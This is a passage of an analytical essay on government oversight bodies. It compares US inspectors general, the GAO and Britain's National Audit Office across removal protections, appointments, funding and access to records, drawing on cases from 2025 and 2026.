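Ronald Reagan dismissed all the sitting inspectors general (IGs) when he took office in 1981 and, after protests, reappointed some of them. Donald Trump removed IGs in his first term, citing little more than lost confidence, and Congress responded by amending the law in 2022. A President must now give Congress 30 days' notice and a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons", according to Law & Crime.

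On 24 January 2025, in the first week of his second term, Trump dismissed 17 IGs without notice. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* reports that the White House personnel office told them in a two-sentence email citing "changing priorities", and that the agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings. An embedded overseer has little time to react to a dismissal because the agency it examines controls its access to buildings and email.

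The White House called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" in a statement. Senators asked the President to supply the notice and the reasons immediately, but they had received no response by the time the court ruled, according to CBS News.

Eight of the 17 sued, including the IGs of the Departments of Defense, State, and Health and Human Services. They asked the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, restore them to their posts and award back pay. On 24 September 2025, Judge Ana Reyes found it "obvious" that Trump had broken the law, but refused to reinstate them. Courts normally order that kind of remedy only to prevent harm that money cannot repair, and in her view the loss of a 30-day notice period was not such a harm. If she reinstated the IGs, the President could send Congress a notice with reasons and dismiss them again a month later.

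Her reasoning shows the statute's weakness. Congress set rules for how a President dismisses an IG but left the decision to him. A President who ignores those rules risks a lawsuit about back pay.

The rule requiring 30 days' notice to Congress, with reasons for each dismissal, would have had some value if Trump had followed it. The 17 inspectors general would have stayed in office for those 30 days, able to finish reports and brief committees, and members of Congress would have read the reasons and perhaps objected. But Congress would still have had no power to stop the dismissals.

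Some of the successors had close ties to the administration. Government Executive reports that the Senate confirmed Cheryl Mason as IG for the Department of Veterans Affairs over Democrats' objections that she had been a senior adviser to its Secretary. Under GAO's auditing standards, a close earlier relationship is a threat to independence, and outsiders would have reason to doubt her reports on the Secretary's decisions. She may still turn out to be a good IG, and she will know the department well.

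Eric Soskin, a former IG of the Department of Transportation, supported the government in the case. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Hon. Eric J. Soskin* (2025), he argued that under the Constitution a President may remove executive officials at will, with only narrow exceptions that do not cover IGs. This view can also be defended on democratic grounds, because voters can hold a President responsible for the executive branch only if he controls it, and they do not elect inspectors general.

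The case is still open. Reyes postponed deciding on back pay until the Supreme Court had ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter*, which concerned a different official. In July 2026 she told both sides to prepare for motions for summary judgment, which ask a judge to decide a case without a trial. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse docket, last updated on 22 July, lists no appeal against her refusal to reinstate the IGs.

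### *Trump v. Slaughter* and what it left open

President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission although the law let him remove commissioners only "for cause" (inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that this restriction was unconstitutional and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed it.

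The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains the majority's reasoning. The Constitution gives "the executive power" to a single President, so any officer who wields part of that power must answer to him. The majority thought this meant he must be able to remove the officer at will. The commission wrote binding regulations, decided cases in-house and sued people in federal court, and the majority considered all of these powers executive.

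Justice Sotomayor pointed out in her dissent that the Constitution does not specifically address removal and that the founders' generation disagreed about it. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be an exception. The Court had upheld removal protection for the Fed's governors the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

Presidentially appointed IGs never had for-cause protection, so the decision took nothing from them directly. It mainly affects reform. In 2021 the House of Representatives voted to let Presidents dismiss IGs only for specified faults, but the law Congress passed the following year required only notice and reasons. If Congress now enacted for-cause protection, a President could challenge it with a much better chance of success than before.

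An inspector general's protection from removal might survive a constitutional challenge, because the Supreme Court did not decide in *Slaughter* what protection Congress may give to "inferior officers", who work under a superior other than the President. Before *Slaughter*, the Court recognised an exception for inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority. IGs fit parts of that description fairly well, since they work under an agency head's general supervision and run none of the agency's programmes. But most IGs of large departments are appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and their investigators can demand documents from private contractors, which looks more like executive power than auditing a department's accounts.

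*Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, July 2026) reports that the first court to consider inferior officers' removal protections after *Slaughter* upheld them. The ruling came from a single district judge, and higher courts may disagree.

The ruling may have indirectly weakened IGs in smaller bodies. Many of those bodies are headed by a commission, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that members of dozens of commissions now likely serve at the President's pleasure. The requirement that two-thirds of a board agree before it dismisses an IG protects the IG less well against a President who can replace the board than against the board itself.

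*Slaughter* also bears on the dismissed IGs' lawsuit. The government's lawyers had argued that even the existing limits on removing IGs infringe the President's powers. The decision strengthens that argument, but a duty to explain a dismissal restricts the President much less than a ban on dismissal, and the Court did not rule on such duties.

This strengthens the case for an overseer outside the executive. If Congress cannot give an embedded overseer a secure post, it can still give one to an official in the legislative branch. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) that the Comptroller General belongs to that branch, and his 15-year term rests on that status. *Slaughter* is about officers who wield the President's power.

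### The vacancy at GAO and the nomination of Eric Ueland

GAO's place outside the executive branch protected it in May 2025, when DOGE tried to assign a team there, as it had at many executive agencies. GAO refused, saying that as a legislative branch agency it was not subject to DOGE, an argument that an inspector general inside an executive agency could not have made.

But being in the legislative branch does not by itself protect an official from dismissal by the President. Trump dismissed the Librarian of Congress in the same month. Like the Comptroller General, the Librarian is a presidential appointee who works for Congress, but no statute restricts who may remove her. The Comptroller General was safer because a statute lists the only ways to remove him.

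Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as Comptroller General ended on 29 December 2025, and Orice Williams Brown, previously GAO's chief operating officer, has led the office in an acting capacity since then. Long vacancies are normal in this post, and acting heads ran GAO for more than two years before each of the last two appointments. The office did not become noticeably milder in 2026. In September it said the administration had acted illegally by cancelling $810 million in spending without Congress's approval.

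When the office of Comptroller General becomes vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders from both parties recommends at least three people to the President under a 1980 law. National Taxpayers Union and POGO's *Selecting the Next Comptroller General*, a guide for journalists, describes how three Presidents waited for the recommendations and chose from them. Reagan picked Charles Bowsher from a list of eight in 1981. In the 1990s and in 2010, the commission failed to agree and the parties sent separate lists.

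Bill Clinton nominated David Walker, but accounts differ on who had proposed him. The guide places him on the Republican list, while *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) places him on the Republican, Democratic and White House lists. In both accounts, Clinton, a Democrat, chose someone Republicans had proposed.

In November 2026, Republican leaders bypassed the congressional commission that recommends candidates for Comptroller General. On a Wednesday afternoon, staff of the Senate Homeland Security Committee asked some Democratic offices for names by 8 a.m. the next day. The committee's chairman, Rand Paul, then announced a hearing for "a nominee to be Comptroller General" without identifying the nominee.

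Paul said in his defence that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the parties had also sent separate lists last time. The parties did send separate lists in 2010, but they did so after about 20 interviews and two years of work, and the commission had published application instructions for anyone who wanted the job.

A court might not stop a President from bypassing the commission. The 1980 law requires the commission to recommend names and lets the President ask for more, but it does not explicitly require him to choose one of them. Congress may have expected Presidents to do so because they want their nominees confirmed.

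On 16 November, Trump nominated Eric Ueland to head GAO. Ueland is deputy director for management at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, which has been in conflict with GAO since Trump's first term. GAO has repeatedly found that the administration unlawfully withheld money that Congress had appropriated. OMB's director, Russell Vought, has called GAO "hyper partisan", according to Krawzak (2026), in *White House budget aide Ueland slated to head GAO*. If the Senate confirms Ueland, he will be responsible for judging his former office's decisions, including some made while he helped to run it.

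Ueland has answered, "I'm not here as a plant," Heckman and Newhouse (2026) reported on the day of his hearing. He also said he had hardly discussed the job with Vought. He knows Congress well from serving as chief of staff to a Senate majority leader and staff director of the Senate Budget Committee. A confirmed Comptroller General would have no obligation to the White House, and Ueland's term would run until about the end of 2041, long after Trump's ends in January 2029.

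POGO's *Congress Must Reject Eric Ueland’s Nomination as GAO Head* (2026) treats the same 15-year term as the danger. One Republican sceptic, John Curtis, has since accepted Ueland's assurance that he would protect GAO's independence, according to Talking Points Memo's *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’* (2026). Curtis may have judged Ueland correctly, but he would have almost no means of enforcing the promise, because secure tenure makes a Comptroller General independent of the senators who confirmed him as well as the President who nominated him.

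The committee had advanced Ueland's nomination by 1 December (Heckman, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee*, 2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, is preventing the Senate from confirming Ueland in a single vote with other nominees. Tillis says he objects to the process because it bypassed Congress, not to Ueland himself (Political Wire, *Thom Tillis Confirms He'll Keep Blocking Nominee*, 2026). On 4 December he was still refusing to let the Senate speed the nomination through, and had called the process a "tactical nuclear weapon" on Senate norms (Raw Story, *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush*, 2026).

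Control of the Senate appears about to change, since Krawzak expects Patty Murray, a Democrat who called the choice "lunacy", to chair the Appropriations Committee next year. That is probably the reason for the hurry, because a nominee who can win a party-line vote in December might have no chance in January.

### Who controls the money

The President has little formal say over GAO's budget request, which he has to pass on to Congress unchanged. Congress sets the budget, and the serious threat in 2025 came from there. That summer the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a bill that would have cut GAO's budget from about $812 million to about $415 million. GAO spends most of its money on staff, so it would have lost a large part of its workforce. After negotiations with the Senate, Congress dropped the cut and in November 2025 kept the budget at roughly its old level.

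The House committee's proposed cut to GAO's budget counts against the claim that a legislature has no reason to weaken its own auditor. No agency under audit could have proposed such a cut and had a committee vote on it the same month. The House committee was able to do so because a single subcommittee writes the first draft of the legislative branch's ordinary spending bill, which funds GAO.

In Britain, the NAO submits an estimate of the money it needs to the Public Accounts Commission, a different body from the Public Accounts Committee that hears its reports. The commission consists of the committee's chair, the Leader of the House of Commons (who is a minister) and seven other MPs, none of whom may be ministers. It takes advice from the Treasury and the committee, changes the estimate if it sees fit, and puts it before the Commons. The Treasury can therefore argue for a smaller NAO budget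 but cannot impose it.

The British way of funding the audit office has two advantages over the American one. Examining the office's budget is the main task of the MPs on the commission, so they get to know the office, and they don't have to weigh its funding against other items in a large spending bill. But the House of Commons still votes on the result, and a government determined to use its majority could presumably get its way, though it would have to openly go against the recommendation of MPs from its own side.

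IGs' funding is less protected. An IG sends a budget request to the agency head, who includes it in the agency's request to the President. If the President asks for less, his budget must show the IG's original figure, and the IG may add a comment if the lower amount would substantially hamper the office. Congress can restore the money. But executive officials control the release of funds during the year, and in October 2025 OMB withheld money from the council that trains and coordinates IGs. It released some of the money the following month, after Republican senators protested.

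### When one party controls both branches

The argument for a legislature-attached auditor depends on legislators wanting to know what the executive has done wrong. Members of the opposition nearly always do, but a majority party that shares the President's programme may not want to learn that his budget office broke the law, especially in an election year. Some GAO findings also embarrass Congress, since it designed the programmes and voted the money.

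Republicans have controlled the White House and both chambers since January 2025, which makes the period a fair test of both designs. Congress did not enforce its own notice rule for IGs. The Senate could have refused to confirm any of their successors until the President gave his reasons for the removals, but it did not hold them all up. A House committee tried to halve GAO's budget, and Republican leaders bypassed the selection commission. GAO nevertheless kept its budget, and the White House has not so far given it a new head. This is because the two chambers disagreed and a few Republican senators resisted, one of whom is about to retire and no longer has to worry about his party's voters. The outcome might well have been different if the Senate leadership had been a little more united.

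GAO has fared better than the IGs, although the evidence covers only two years under one President. A President could dismiss 17 IGs by email in an evening, whereas weakening GAO required committee votes, a hearing and the consent of senators. Any of these steps could fail, and all of them gave opponents time to organise. Attachment to a legislature makes the executive's attempts to weaken an overseer slower and more public, but they can still succeed when one party holds both branches.

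Britain faces this problem almost permanently, and its main safeguard is that the Prime Minister needs an opposition MP's agreement to choose a new Comptroller and Auditor General. The American selection commission gives the minority much less power. When one party controls both chambers, it holds six of the ten seats, and those six can send the President their own list, as Democrats did in 2010. When the commission was skipped in 2026, Democrats lost a chance to question candidates and object early, but they would not have had a veto anyway.

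Some reformers would remove the President from the process of choosing GAO's head. Members of Congress proposed this as early as the 1970s, but the White House objected that GAO still performed some executive functions and so needed a presidentially appointed head. The 1980 commission was the compromise. GAO has since lost nearly all of those functions, which removes most of the reason for the President's role.

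Congress has recent models for changing how the Comptroller General is appointed. In 2023 it gave a bipartisan commission of its own members the power to appoint the Architect of the Capitol, who looks after its buildings. In June 2026 the House passed a bill to let Congress appoint the Librarian of Congress. Representative Ed Case, a Democrat, introduced a bill in December 2025 that would let Congress appoint the Comptroller General as well.

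Taking the appointment away from the president would remove the oddest feature of the present system, in which the head of the executive branch chooses the person who audits it. But if the existing commission made the appointment by majority vote, a party that controlled both chambers could fill the post with its six votes. The Senate would no longer have to confirm the choice, so a senator like Tillis could not block it. Requiring at least seven of the ten votes would force that party to win over someone from the other side. It would also make long vacancies more likely, though GAO has so far come through them quite well.

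## Legal rights of access and what the overseer actually sees

An auditor with a secure post and a decent budget still has to get hold of the evidence. Suppose a ministry keeps a spreadsheet of payments to a minister's former business partner. The auditor may have a legal right to see it, but if the ministry refuses, she needs a way to enforce that right, such as a court order or a committee that can summon and embarrass officials. She also has to know, or at least suspect, that the spreadsheet exists before she can ask for it.

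Access laws mostly establish a right to records, and some also cover enforcement, but a statute can do little to make an auditor aware of a record that nobody has mentioned to her. These differences matter when choosing between an inside and an outside overseer, because people usually credit the insider with better access without saying whether they mean legal rights, enforcement, or knowledge of which records exist.

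### How GAO gets from a request to a lawsuit

Congress gave GAO a right to see agencies' records in 1921 but no power to sue for them until 1980. The procedure is in the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records*, which lawyers cite as 31 U.S.C. 716. It has four steps:

1. GAO asks for the record and waits a "reasonable time", which the statute does not define.
2. The Comptroller General writes to the head of the agency, stating the legal authority for the request and the reason for it. The head has 20 days to reply and must describe what the agency is withholding and why.
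3. If GAO still hasn't seen the record, the Comptroller General may send a report on the refusal to the President, the director of OMB, the Attorney General, the agency head and Congress.
4. After another 20 days, the Comptroller General may sue the agency head in the federal district court in Washington. The court can punish anyone who disobeys its order.

Getting from the formal letter to court therefore takes at least 40 days, after weeks or months of ordinary requests.

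During the second 20-day period, the President or the OMB director can block the lawsuit with a certificate. The certificate must state that the record falls under one of two exemptions in the freedom of information law (roughly, internal deliberations and legal advice, or law enforcement files) and that releasing it could substantially impair the government's operations. The President or director must explain the reasons fully and cannot delegate the decision. These are serious conditions, but the executive branch itself decides whether they are met.

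GAO's power to sue has worked mostly as a threat. In 2000, GAO wanted records on how the executive branch approved United Nations peacekeeping operations. The Congressional Research Service's *Walker v. Cheney* describes how three bodies responded. The State Department negotiated after receiving the formal letter and gave GAO reasonable access. The Defense Department reached an agreement with GAO after GAO filed its report. GAO resolved both disputes without going to court. The National Security Council, which advises the President, continued to resist, and the OMB director signed a certificate that stopped GAO from suing.

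### *Walker v. Cheney* and the 2017 law

GAO did not use its power to sue an agency until 2002, when it sued Vice President Dick Cheney. In January 2001 President George W. Bush had set up a group under Cheney to propose an energy policy. Two House Democrats, John Dingell and Henry Waxman, heard that the group had met privately with outsiders, including political donors, and asked GAO to find out who had attended.

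*Walker v. Cheney* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia) sets out the dispute in detail. GAO opened its investigation in May 2001, and the Vice President's lawyer questioned its authority within days. David Walker, the Comptroller General, sent a formal demand on 18 July. He soon dropped his request for the most sensitive items, the minutes and notes of the meetings. On 17 August he filed the report required by statute. Neither Bush nor the OMB director signed a certificate to block a lawsuit, so Walker was free to sue. He sued on 22 February 2002, after a pause following the attacks of 11 September.

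The court dismissed the case that December without deciding whether GAO had a right to the records. To sue in federal court, a plaintiff needs "standing", meaning a concrete injury of its own. The judge held that Walker had suffered no personal injury and was acting only as an agent of Congress. He found the injury to Congress too vague, because neither chamber nor any committee had subpoenaed the information or authorised the suit. Four Democratic senators who chaired committees had written to urge Walker on, but they did so as individuals.

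By then GAO's investigation had been open for 19 months, and the energy policy had been public for nearly all of that time. GAO had obtained very little beyond some expense records and the names of six staff members.

GAO decided not to appeal. It said the ruling applied only to the unusual facts of the case and that it could still sue in others. That may be right, since a suit against an ordinary department would not involve the Vice President's office. But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that nothing in the decision clearly limits it to Presidents and Vice Presidents. On a broad reading, GAO would still have a right to agency records but no means of enforcing it. Agencies that had negotiated because they feared a lawsuit would then have less reason to do so.

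The U.S. Congress responded more than 14 years later, in January 2017, with the *GAO Access and Oversight Act of 2017* (2017). The Act added a paragraph to section 716 authorising the Comptroller General to obtain the records his duties require, "including through the bringing of civil actions". It also requires courts to treat this authorisation as continuing until Congress repeals it. The wording seems designed to answer the judge in *Walker*, who had doubted that a general power enacted in 1980 showed that Congress in 2002 wanted that particular suit.

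The new paragraph strengthens GAO's case for standing but doesn't guarantee it, because standing is a constitutional requirement that Congress cannot remove by statute. A judge could accept that Congress has authorised the suit and still find GAO's injury too abstract. GAO would have the best chance if a committee had subpoenaed the same records first, but a committee whose majority supports the President is unlikely to do that.

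The 2017 act also ended a dispute over GAO's access to the National Directory of New Hires, a Department of Health and Human Services database of people who have recently started jobs. The database would help auditors check whether people who receive means-tested benefits have undeclared earnings. GAO had tried for years to get it, according to a Senate speech in the Congressional Record (2017). The act overturned the conclusion of Justice Department lawyers, in *GAO Access to National Directory of New Hires*, that a confidentiality rule in the Social Security Act overrode GAO's general right to records.

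### Intelligence agencies and the Federal Reserve

Section 716 bars GAO from suing for records of activities that the President designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. GAO still has the right to ask for these records, but because it cannot sue, an intelligence agency can decide for itself how much to cooperate. The section also bars lawsuits over records that another statute specifically exempts from disclosure to GAO.

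Congress restricted what GAO may audit at the Federal Reserve. The U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title bars GAO from auditing the Fed's decisions on monetary policy, its dealings with foreign central banks, transactions that its interest-rate committee directs, and internal discussions of these subjects. Defenders of these limits usually argue, reasonably, that politicians could otherwise order an audit whenever they disliked an interest-rate decision.

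After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress made an exception for the Fed's emergency lending. GAO may now examine whether the Fed has adequate controls over a lending programme, whether it takes enough collateral and whether it unfairly favours some borrowers. But GAO must withhold the borrowers' names even from Congress, its own principal, until the Fed publishes them or a year has passed since the programme ended.

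### How agencies refused GAO in 2025 and 2026

Agencies resisted GAO under earlier presidents too. During the Biden administration, the Education Department regularly delayed giving GAO information on student aid applications, and members of Congress had to step in. When GAO studied the effects of a senator's 11-month block on military promotions, none of the 12 generals, admirals and civilian leaders it approached would talk. Both examples come from NOTUS's *The Trump Administration Keeps Ghosting Its Congressional Watchdog* (2026).

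Since January 2025, the refusals have become more frequent and more direct. GAO's leaders told staff in May 2026 that they had faced "significant access issues", and they named OMB, the Small Business Administration and three Cabinet departments as especially uncooperative. The best-documented case is an audit from March 2025 to September 2026 of DOGE's access to computer systems.

Four of the six agencies covered in GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reported that DOGE teams had access to more than 23 systems in all, some of which held personal information. GAO could not determine whether team members could change the data or only read it. The Small Business Administration and the Department of Veterans Affairs did not answer GAO's questions about access. The Education Department supplied signed copies of its computer rules for five of its six team members and ignored repeated requests for the sixth.

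*Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Education Department cited pending lawsuits or the nature of the information as reasons for withholding it. GAO replied that it had routinely obtained such material in earlier cybersecurity audits and had kept it confidential. GAO has the stronger argument, because section 716 contains no exception for pending lawsuits and requires GAO to protect a record as strictly as the agency must.

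The top lawyer at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration argued that GAO had no authority to audit at the request of a committee's "ranking member", its senior member from the minority party. The statute's wording gives this some support, because it requires GAO to act when a *committee* asks. But the statute also tells the Comptroller General to evaluate programmes on his own initiative, so it seems irrelevant who suggested the audit. If the objection succeeded, it would do the most damage when one party controls both Congress and the White House, because the minority is then the group most likely to ask for an audit.

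GAO has partly worked around refusals by using public sources. For a report on the administration's reorganisation of the CFPB, it relied mainly on court filings, official notices and press releases, because the bureau would not meet GAO staff. In August 2026 GAO published what it could find about DOGE's personnel. It had asked the White House and 25 agencies, ten of which sent nothing, according to NOTUS's *Congress’ Watchdog Is Still Struggling to Get Answers on DOGE*. Nine agencies gave details of about 60 people. GAO identified nearly 150 others from public information and court filings, so the agencies' answers covered fewer than a third of the total.

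GAO still has access to some agency records. Its general counsel told NOTUS that "for most of our work, we're getting what we need". But GAO has an interest in good relations with agencies, and outsiders can't check the claim because GAO doesn't count how many of its audits run into trouble. GAO did get useful records from the Treasury, and found that a DOGE team member had sent payment information to another agency's team without encrypting it or getting approval. It reported this in April 2026. The team's access dated from the first months of 2025, so Congress learned of the lapse about a year afterwards.

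GAO's leaders advised staff facing a reluctant agency to consider narrowing their requests, track deadlines and bring in supervisors or members of Congress. This advice makes sense if GAO doubts it would win in court. It also means an agency can often reduce what GAO sees by being slow.

### The NAO's right to documents

The British law is much shorter. Section 8 of the 1983 act gives the Comptroller and Auditor General access "at all reasonable times" to the documents he reasonably requires for a value-for-money examination, and he can demand explanations from whoever holds them. The section has no exception for intelligence or monetary policy. It sets no deadline for a reply and does not authorize a lawsuit if a department refuses.

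The UK Parliament left enforcement of the NAO's access rights to political pressure. If a department obstructs the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General can tell the Public Accounts Committee, which can publicly question the department's accounting officer, a senior civil servant with good reason to avoid that. This is quicker than a lawsuit and does not depend on a judge's view of standing, but it works only if the committee's MPs are willing to press the matter.

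Section 8 originally covered only documents that the department under examination held or controlled. If a ministry paid a company to run a prison and the company kept the staffing records, the auditor might have no right to see them. A 2000 act widened the auditor's access, and a 2003 order extended it to documents held by many contractors and recipients of government grants.

Legal rights of access don't help an auditor who doesn't know what to ask for, and the Ministry of Defence's Afghan data breach is a good test of that weakness. In February 2022 an official mistakenly emailed out a spreadsheet with the details of nearly 19,000 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, and the following month the High Court granted an injunction that banned anyone from reporting the leak or the injunction itself. The government then began relocating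 some of the people at risk under a secret scheme, which the public learned about only when the court lifted the order in July 2025.

Section 8 still covered the ministry's files on the breach after they became secret, because they were still the ministry's documents. But the injunction cut off the usual ways an outside auditor hears of a problem. Journalists who knew about the leak could not publish, and MPs who had never heard of the scheme could not propose that the NAO examine it. The auditors therefore depended on the ministry to tell them, and section 8 does not require a department to volunteer information.

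The auditors might have noticed the spending on their own. The accounts had to include the money somewhere, and an auditor testing a sample of payments could have come across flights and hotel bills for Afghan families. But Britain was also running public schemes to relocate Afghans at the time, so the bills might have seemed normal.

An internal auditor at the ministry would have been more likely to notice, but could still have missed it, because working in the same building doesn't give an auditor access to a secret that officials restrict to a short list of people.

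### Inspectors general inside agency systems

An inspector general's (IG's) staff can often open documents directly in their agency's cloud computing systems, without asking anyone to find and send them, as Just Security's *Should Inspectors General be Moved to the Legislative Branch?* (2025) explains. This saves time, and the people under investigation may not learn which files the IG has opened, whereas a formal request shows the agency what the auditor is interested in.

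The legal right to this access has been less secure than it looks. The 1978 act gave IGs access to "all records" available to their agencies, but in July 2015 Justice Department lawyers concluded that laws protecting wiretaps, grand jury evidence and consumer credit reports could override that phrase. They thought the department could share such material with its own IG for some purposes but had to withhold it for others. An IG examining how federal agents used wiretaps might then need permission from the department he was investigating.

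Congress reversed this in the Inspector General Empowerment Act of 2016. An agency may now rely on another law to withhold records from its IG only if that law expressly mentions inspectors general and expressly limits their access. The act also made it easier for IGs to compare records across databases, as Wilhelm notes. For instance, an IG can match a list of benefit recipients against a government payroll without following the procedures that a privacy law imposes on other agencies.

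In the disputes over the IGs' records and GAO's access to the new-hires database, government lawyers concluded that a specific secrecy law outweighed a general right of access. Congress overruled them in December 2016 for the IGs and in January 2017 for GAO. The Justice Department's IG had no stronger legal argument than GAO did, despite working inside the department.

IGs have less power than GAO to enforce their access rights. They can subpoena private companies but not federal agencies, and the law gives them no route to court like GAO's. If an agency refuses to cooperate, its IG complains to the agency head and then to Congress, which can work if Congress cares enough. When the Commerce Department threatened to withhold records from its IG, Congress used funding for the department's top lawyer as leverage, and the IG got access.

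Complaining to Congress did not work for René Rocque at the Education Department in 2025. She reported "unreasonable denials and repeated delays" when her office asked for documents, interviews and information. Less than two weeks later, in June, President Trump replaced her. He wrote to Congress that he did so because new leadership would better reflect his administration's "changed priorities".

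Whatever his motive, the sequence of events is discouraging for other IGs thinking of complaining to Congress. Rocque had an office inside the department and the legal right of access, as strengthened in 2016, but these were not enough, partly because much of what an investigator needs is not in a database. To learn why a department cut a particular team, she has to interview the managers who made the decision, and they can cancel the meeting.

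### One suspected misuse of a database, three offices

Suppose that on 1 March a clerk at a benefits agency copies the records of 40,000 claimants and sells them to a debt collector. A colleague notices something odd a week later. The system logs every download but deletes each log after 90 days, so the log of this download will be deleted on 30 May.

If the agency has an IG, the colleague can call the IG's hotline on 8 March. An investigator opens the log the next day, sees the download and saves a copy. She then has the evidence most likely to vanish before she starts the slower work of subpoenaing the debt collector and persuading a prosecutor to take the case.

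GAO would probably hear about the case later. A newspaper reports the leak on 10 April, a committee asks GAO to investigate on 20 April, and GAO asks the agency for its logs on 20 May. A cooperative agency could still produce the log in time. If the agency stalls, the Comptroller General might send a formal letter on 20 June and a report on 10 July, and could sue from 31 July. By then the log would have been gone for two months, unless someone had preserved it.

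If a clerk in a British department were stealing claimants' records, the NAO would most likely come across the problem during its yearly audit. An auditor might ask about access to the records and find that 600 people can download them and nobody reviews the logs. She may never identify the clerk, but her finding could prevent another theft, which prosecuting the clerk might not do.

| Office | First hears of it | First asks for or opens the log | If the agency refuses | Most likely result |
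|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | 8 March, from a colleague | 9 March, directly | Complaint to the agency head, then Congress | A case against the clerk |
| GAO | 10 April, from the press | 20 May, by request | Lawsuit from 31 July | A public report on the agency's controls |
| NAO | October, during its yearly audit | October, by request | Public Accounts Committee questions the accounting officer | Criticism of the department's controls |

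The dates are invented, except for the 20-day periods. A lucky outsider could do much better. GAO also runs a hotline, and NAO staff talk to departments and their internal auditors throughout the year.

A similar case at the National Labor Relations Board, which handles disputes between employers and unions, shows that the delays are realistic. On 14 April 2025 a member of the board's IT staff told Congress that DOGE team members had arrived in March and unlawfully entered its case management systems. GAO reviewed the sign-in logs for the team's accounts and reported in April 2026 that it had found no sign-ins between 16 April and 25 July 2025. That period began after the allegation, so the review did not cover what happened in March, which the board's own IG was investigating.

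The employee in that case went to Congress, which is understandable. Suppose the agency's head had ordered the clerk to copy the claimants' records. The colleague might then hesitate to call the IG's office, which works under the head's general supervision. The head could not lawfully stop an ordinary investigation of this kind, but he could delay interviews, and the President could dismiss the IG. In the first few days, the IG could still get the log faster than GAO. After that, GAO might be better placed, because nobody at the agency can remove GAO's staff or lock them out of their own offices.

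### How much of the insider's advantage is law

Legal rights explain very little of the difference between what an IG sees and what GAO sees. An IG's right to records is now somewhat firmer than GAO's, mainly because fewer secrecy laws can override it. GAO has the stronger enforcement power on paper, since it can at least try to sue. The IG's advantage comes mostly from being inside the agency, with an account on its system and colleagues who know where the IG's office is and what it does.

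A law can provide some of that presence. Congress could require agencies to give GAO permanent read-only accounts on their main systems, so that GAO would no longer have to ask for each record. DOGE's history suggests that the technical obstacles are small. The executive order that created it told agency heads to give it "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", as well as to software and IT systems. At the Treasury, its team had broad access to payment systems within weeks. GAO then spent 18 months asking six agencies what DOGE teams could see and did not get a full answer. Both DOGE and GAO came from outside those agencies, but DOGE had the support of the President, who can dismiss the people who run them.

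Even with an account on the system, GAO would not know which of several million files to open. IGs often learn that from an employee who has seen something odd and trusts them enough to mention it. Congress can protect these employees from retaliation, but it can't make them trust an IG who may be gone in two weeks.

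## What each office can do with a finding, and the case for moving inspectors general to Congress

With few exceptions, GAO, the NAO and inspectors general (IGs) cannot fine anyone, cancel a contract or order a department to change its rules, so they need others to act on their findings. They can publish those findings and press for a response, and many IGs can also search premises and arrest people. These powers depend partly on which branch of government an office belongs to, which complicates the proposal to protect IGs from the President by moving them to Congress.

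### GAO and the NAO after a report comes out

GAO usually makes recommendations based on its findings, which agencies are free to reject. The head of the agency has 180 days to tell Congress in writing what the agency has done about the recommendations, and GAO tracks each one on a public list. Members of Congress can use the list when they write laws, set budgets or question officials. GAO's one stronger power comes from the Impoundment Control Act of 1974, which lets the Comptroller General sue for the release of money that the President has unlawfully withheld.

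GAO can't control what Congress does with a report. In September 2024 a House committee asked it to study how the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), the IGs' coordinating body, handles complaints against IGs and their senior staff. GAO (2026) found that the council had reviewed many cases late and failed to document others properly. GAO made eight recommendations, and the council accepted all of them.

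On 1 July the House Oversight Committee (2026) demanded immediate action and asked for documents to help it choose "the best legislative solutions". Three weeks later House Republicans had a bill to abolish the council. *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that the bill's supporters cited GAO's report to argue for abolition. In that report, GAO had asked the council to keep to its existing deadlines and document its cases properly.

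In Britain, a critical report from the National Audit Office (NAO) often leads to a hearing. The NAO first checks the facts with the department so that the two sides don't spend the hearing arguing over figures. The Public Accounts Committee then questions senior officials and usually publishes its own report, to which the government must respond publicly, according to the NAO. The government can reject the committee's recommendations, but it has to say so.

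Because the NAO may not question the merits of a policy, the hearing is mostly about how officials carried it out. An official could try to use that limit to avoid blame for a wasteful scheme by saying that the minister insisted on it. The British system partly addresses this by letting an accounting officer who thinks a scheme is poor value ask the minister for a written order to proceed. A copy goes to the Comptroller and Auditor General, so if the money is later wasted, the committee knows who made the decision.

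### What an inspector general can do

IGs' recommendations aren't binding either. Just Security reports that Democratic staff of a Senate committee estimated agencies could save up to $175 billion by carrying out the open recommendations of the IGs whom President Trump dismissed. Democrats had a reason to make that figure large, and agencies would probably never have achieved some of the savings. But even a tenth of that amount would be several times what all the IG offices cost.

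IGs have much more power in criminal cases. Many of their investigators can obtain search warrants, carry firearms and make arrests. An investigator could ask a judge for a warrant to search the home of the clerk who sold claimants' records and seize his phone. The IG must report suspected federal crimes promptly to the Attorney General, and a prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. This works well enough for a clerk, but it is less reliable when the suspect is a friend of the President, because the President can dismiss the Attorney General.

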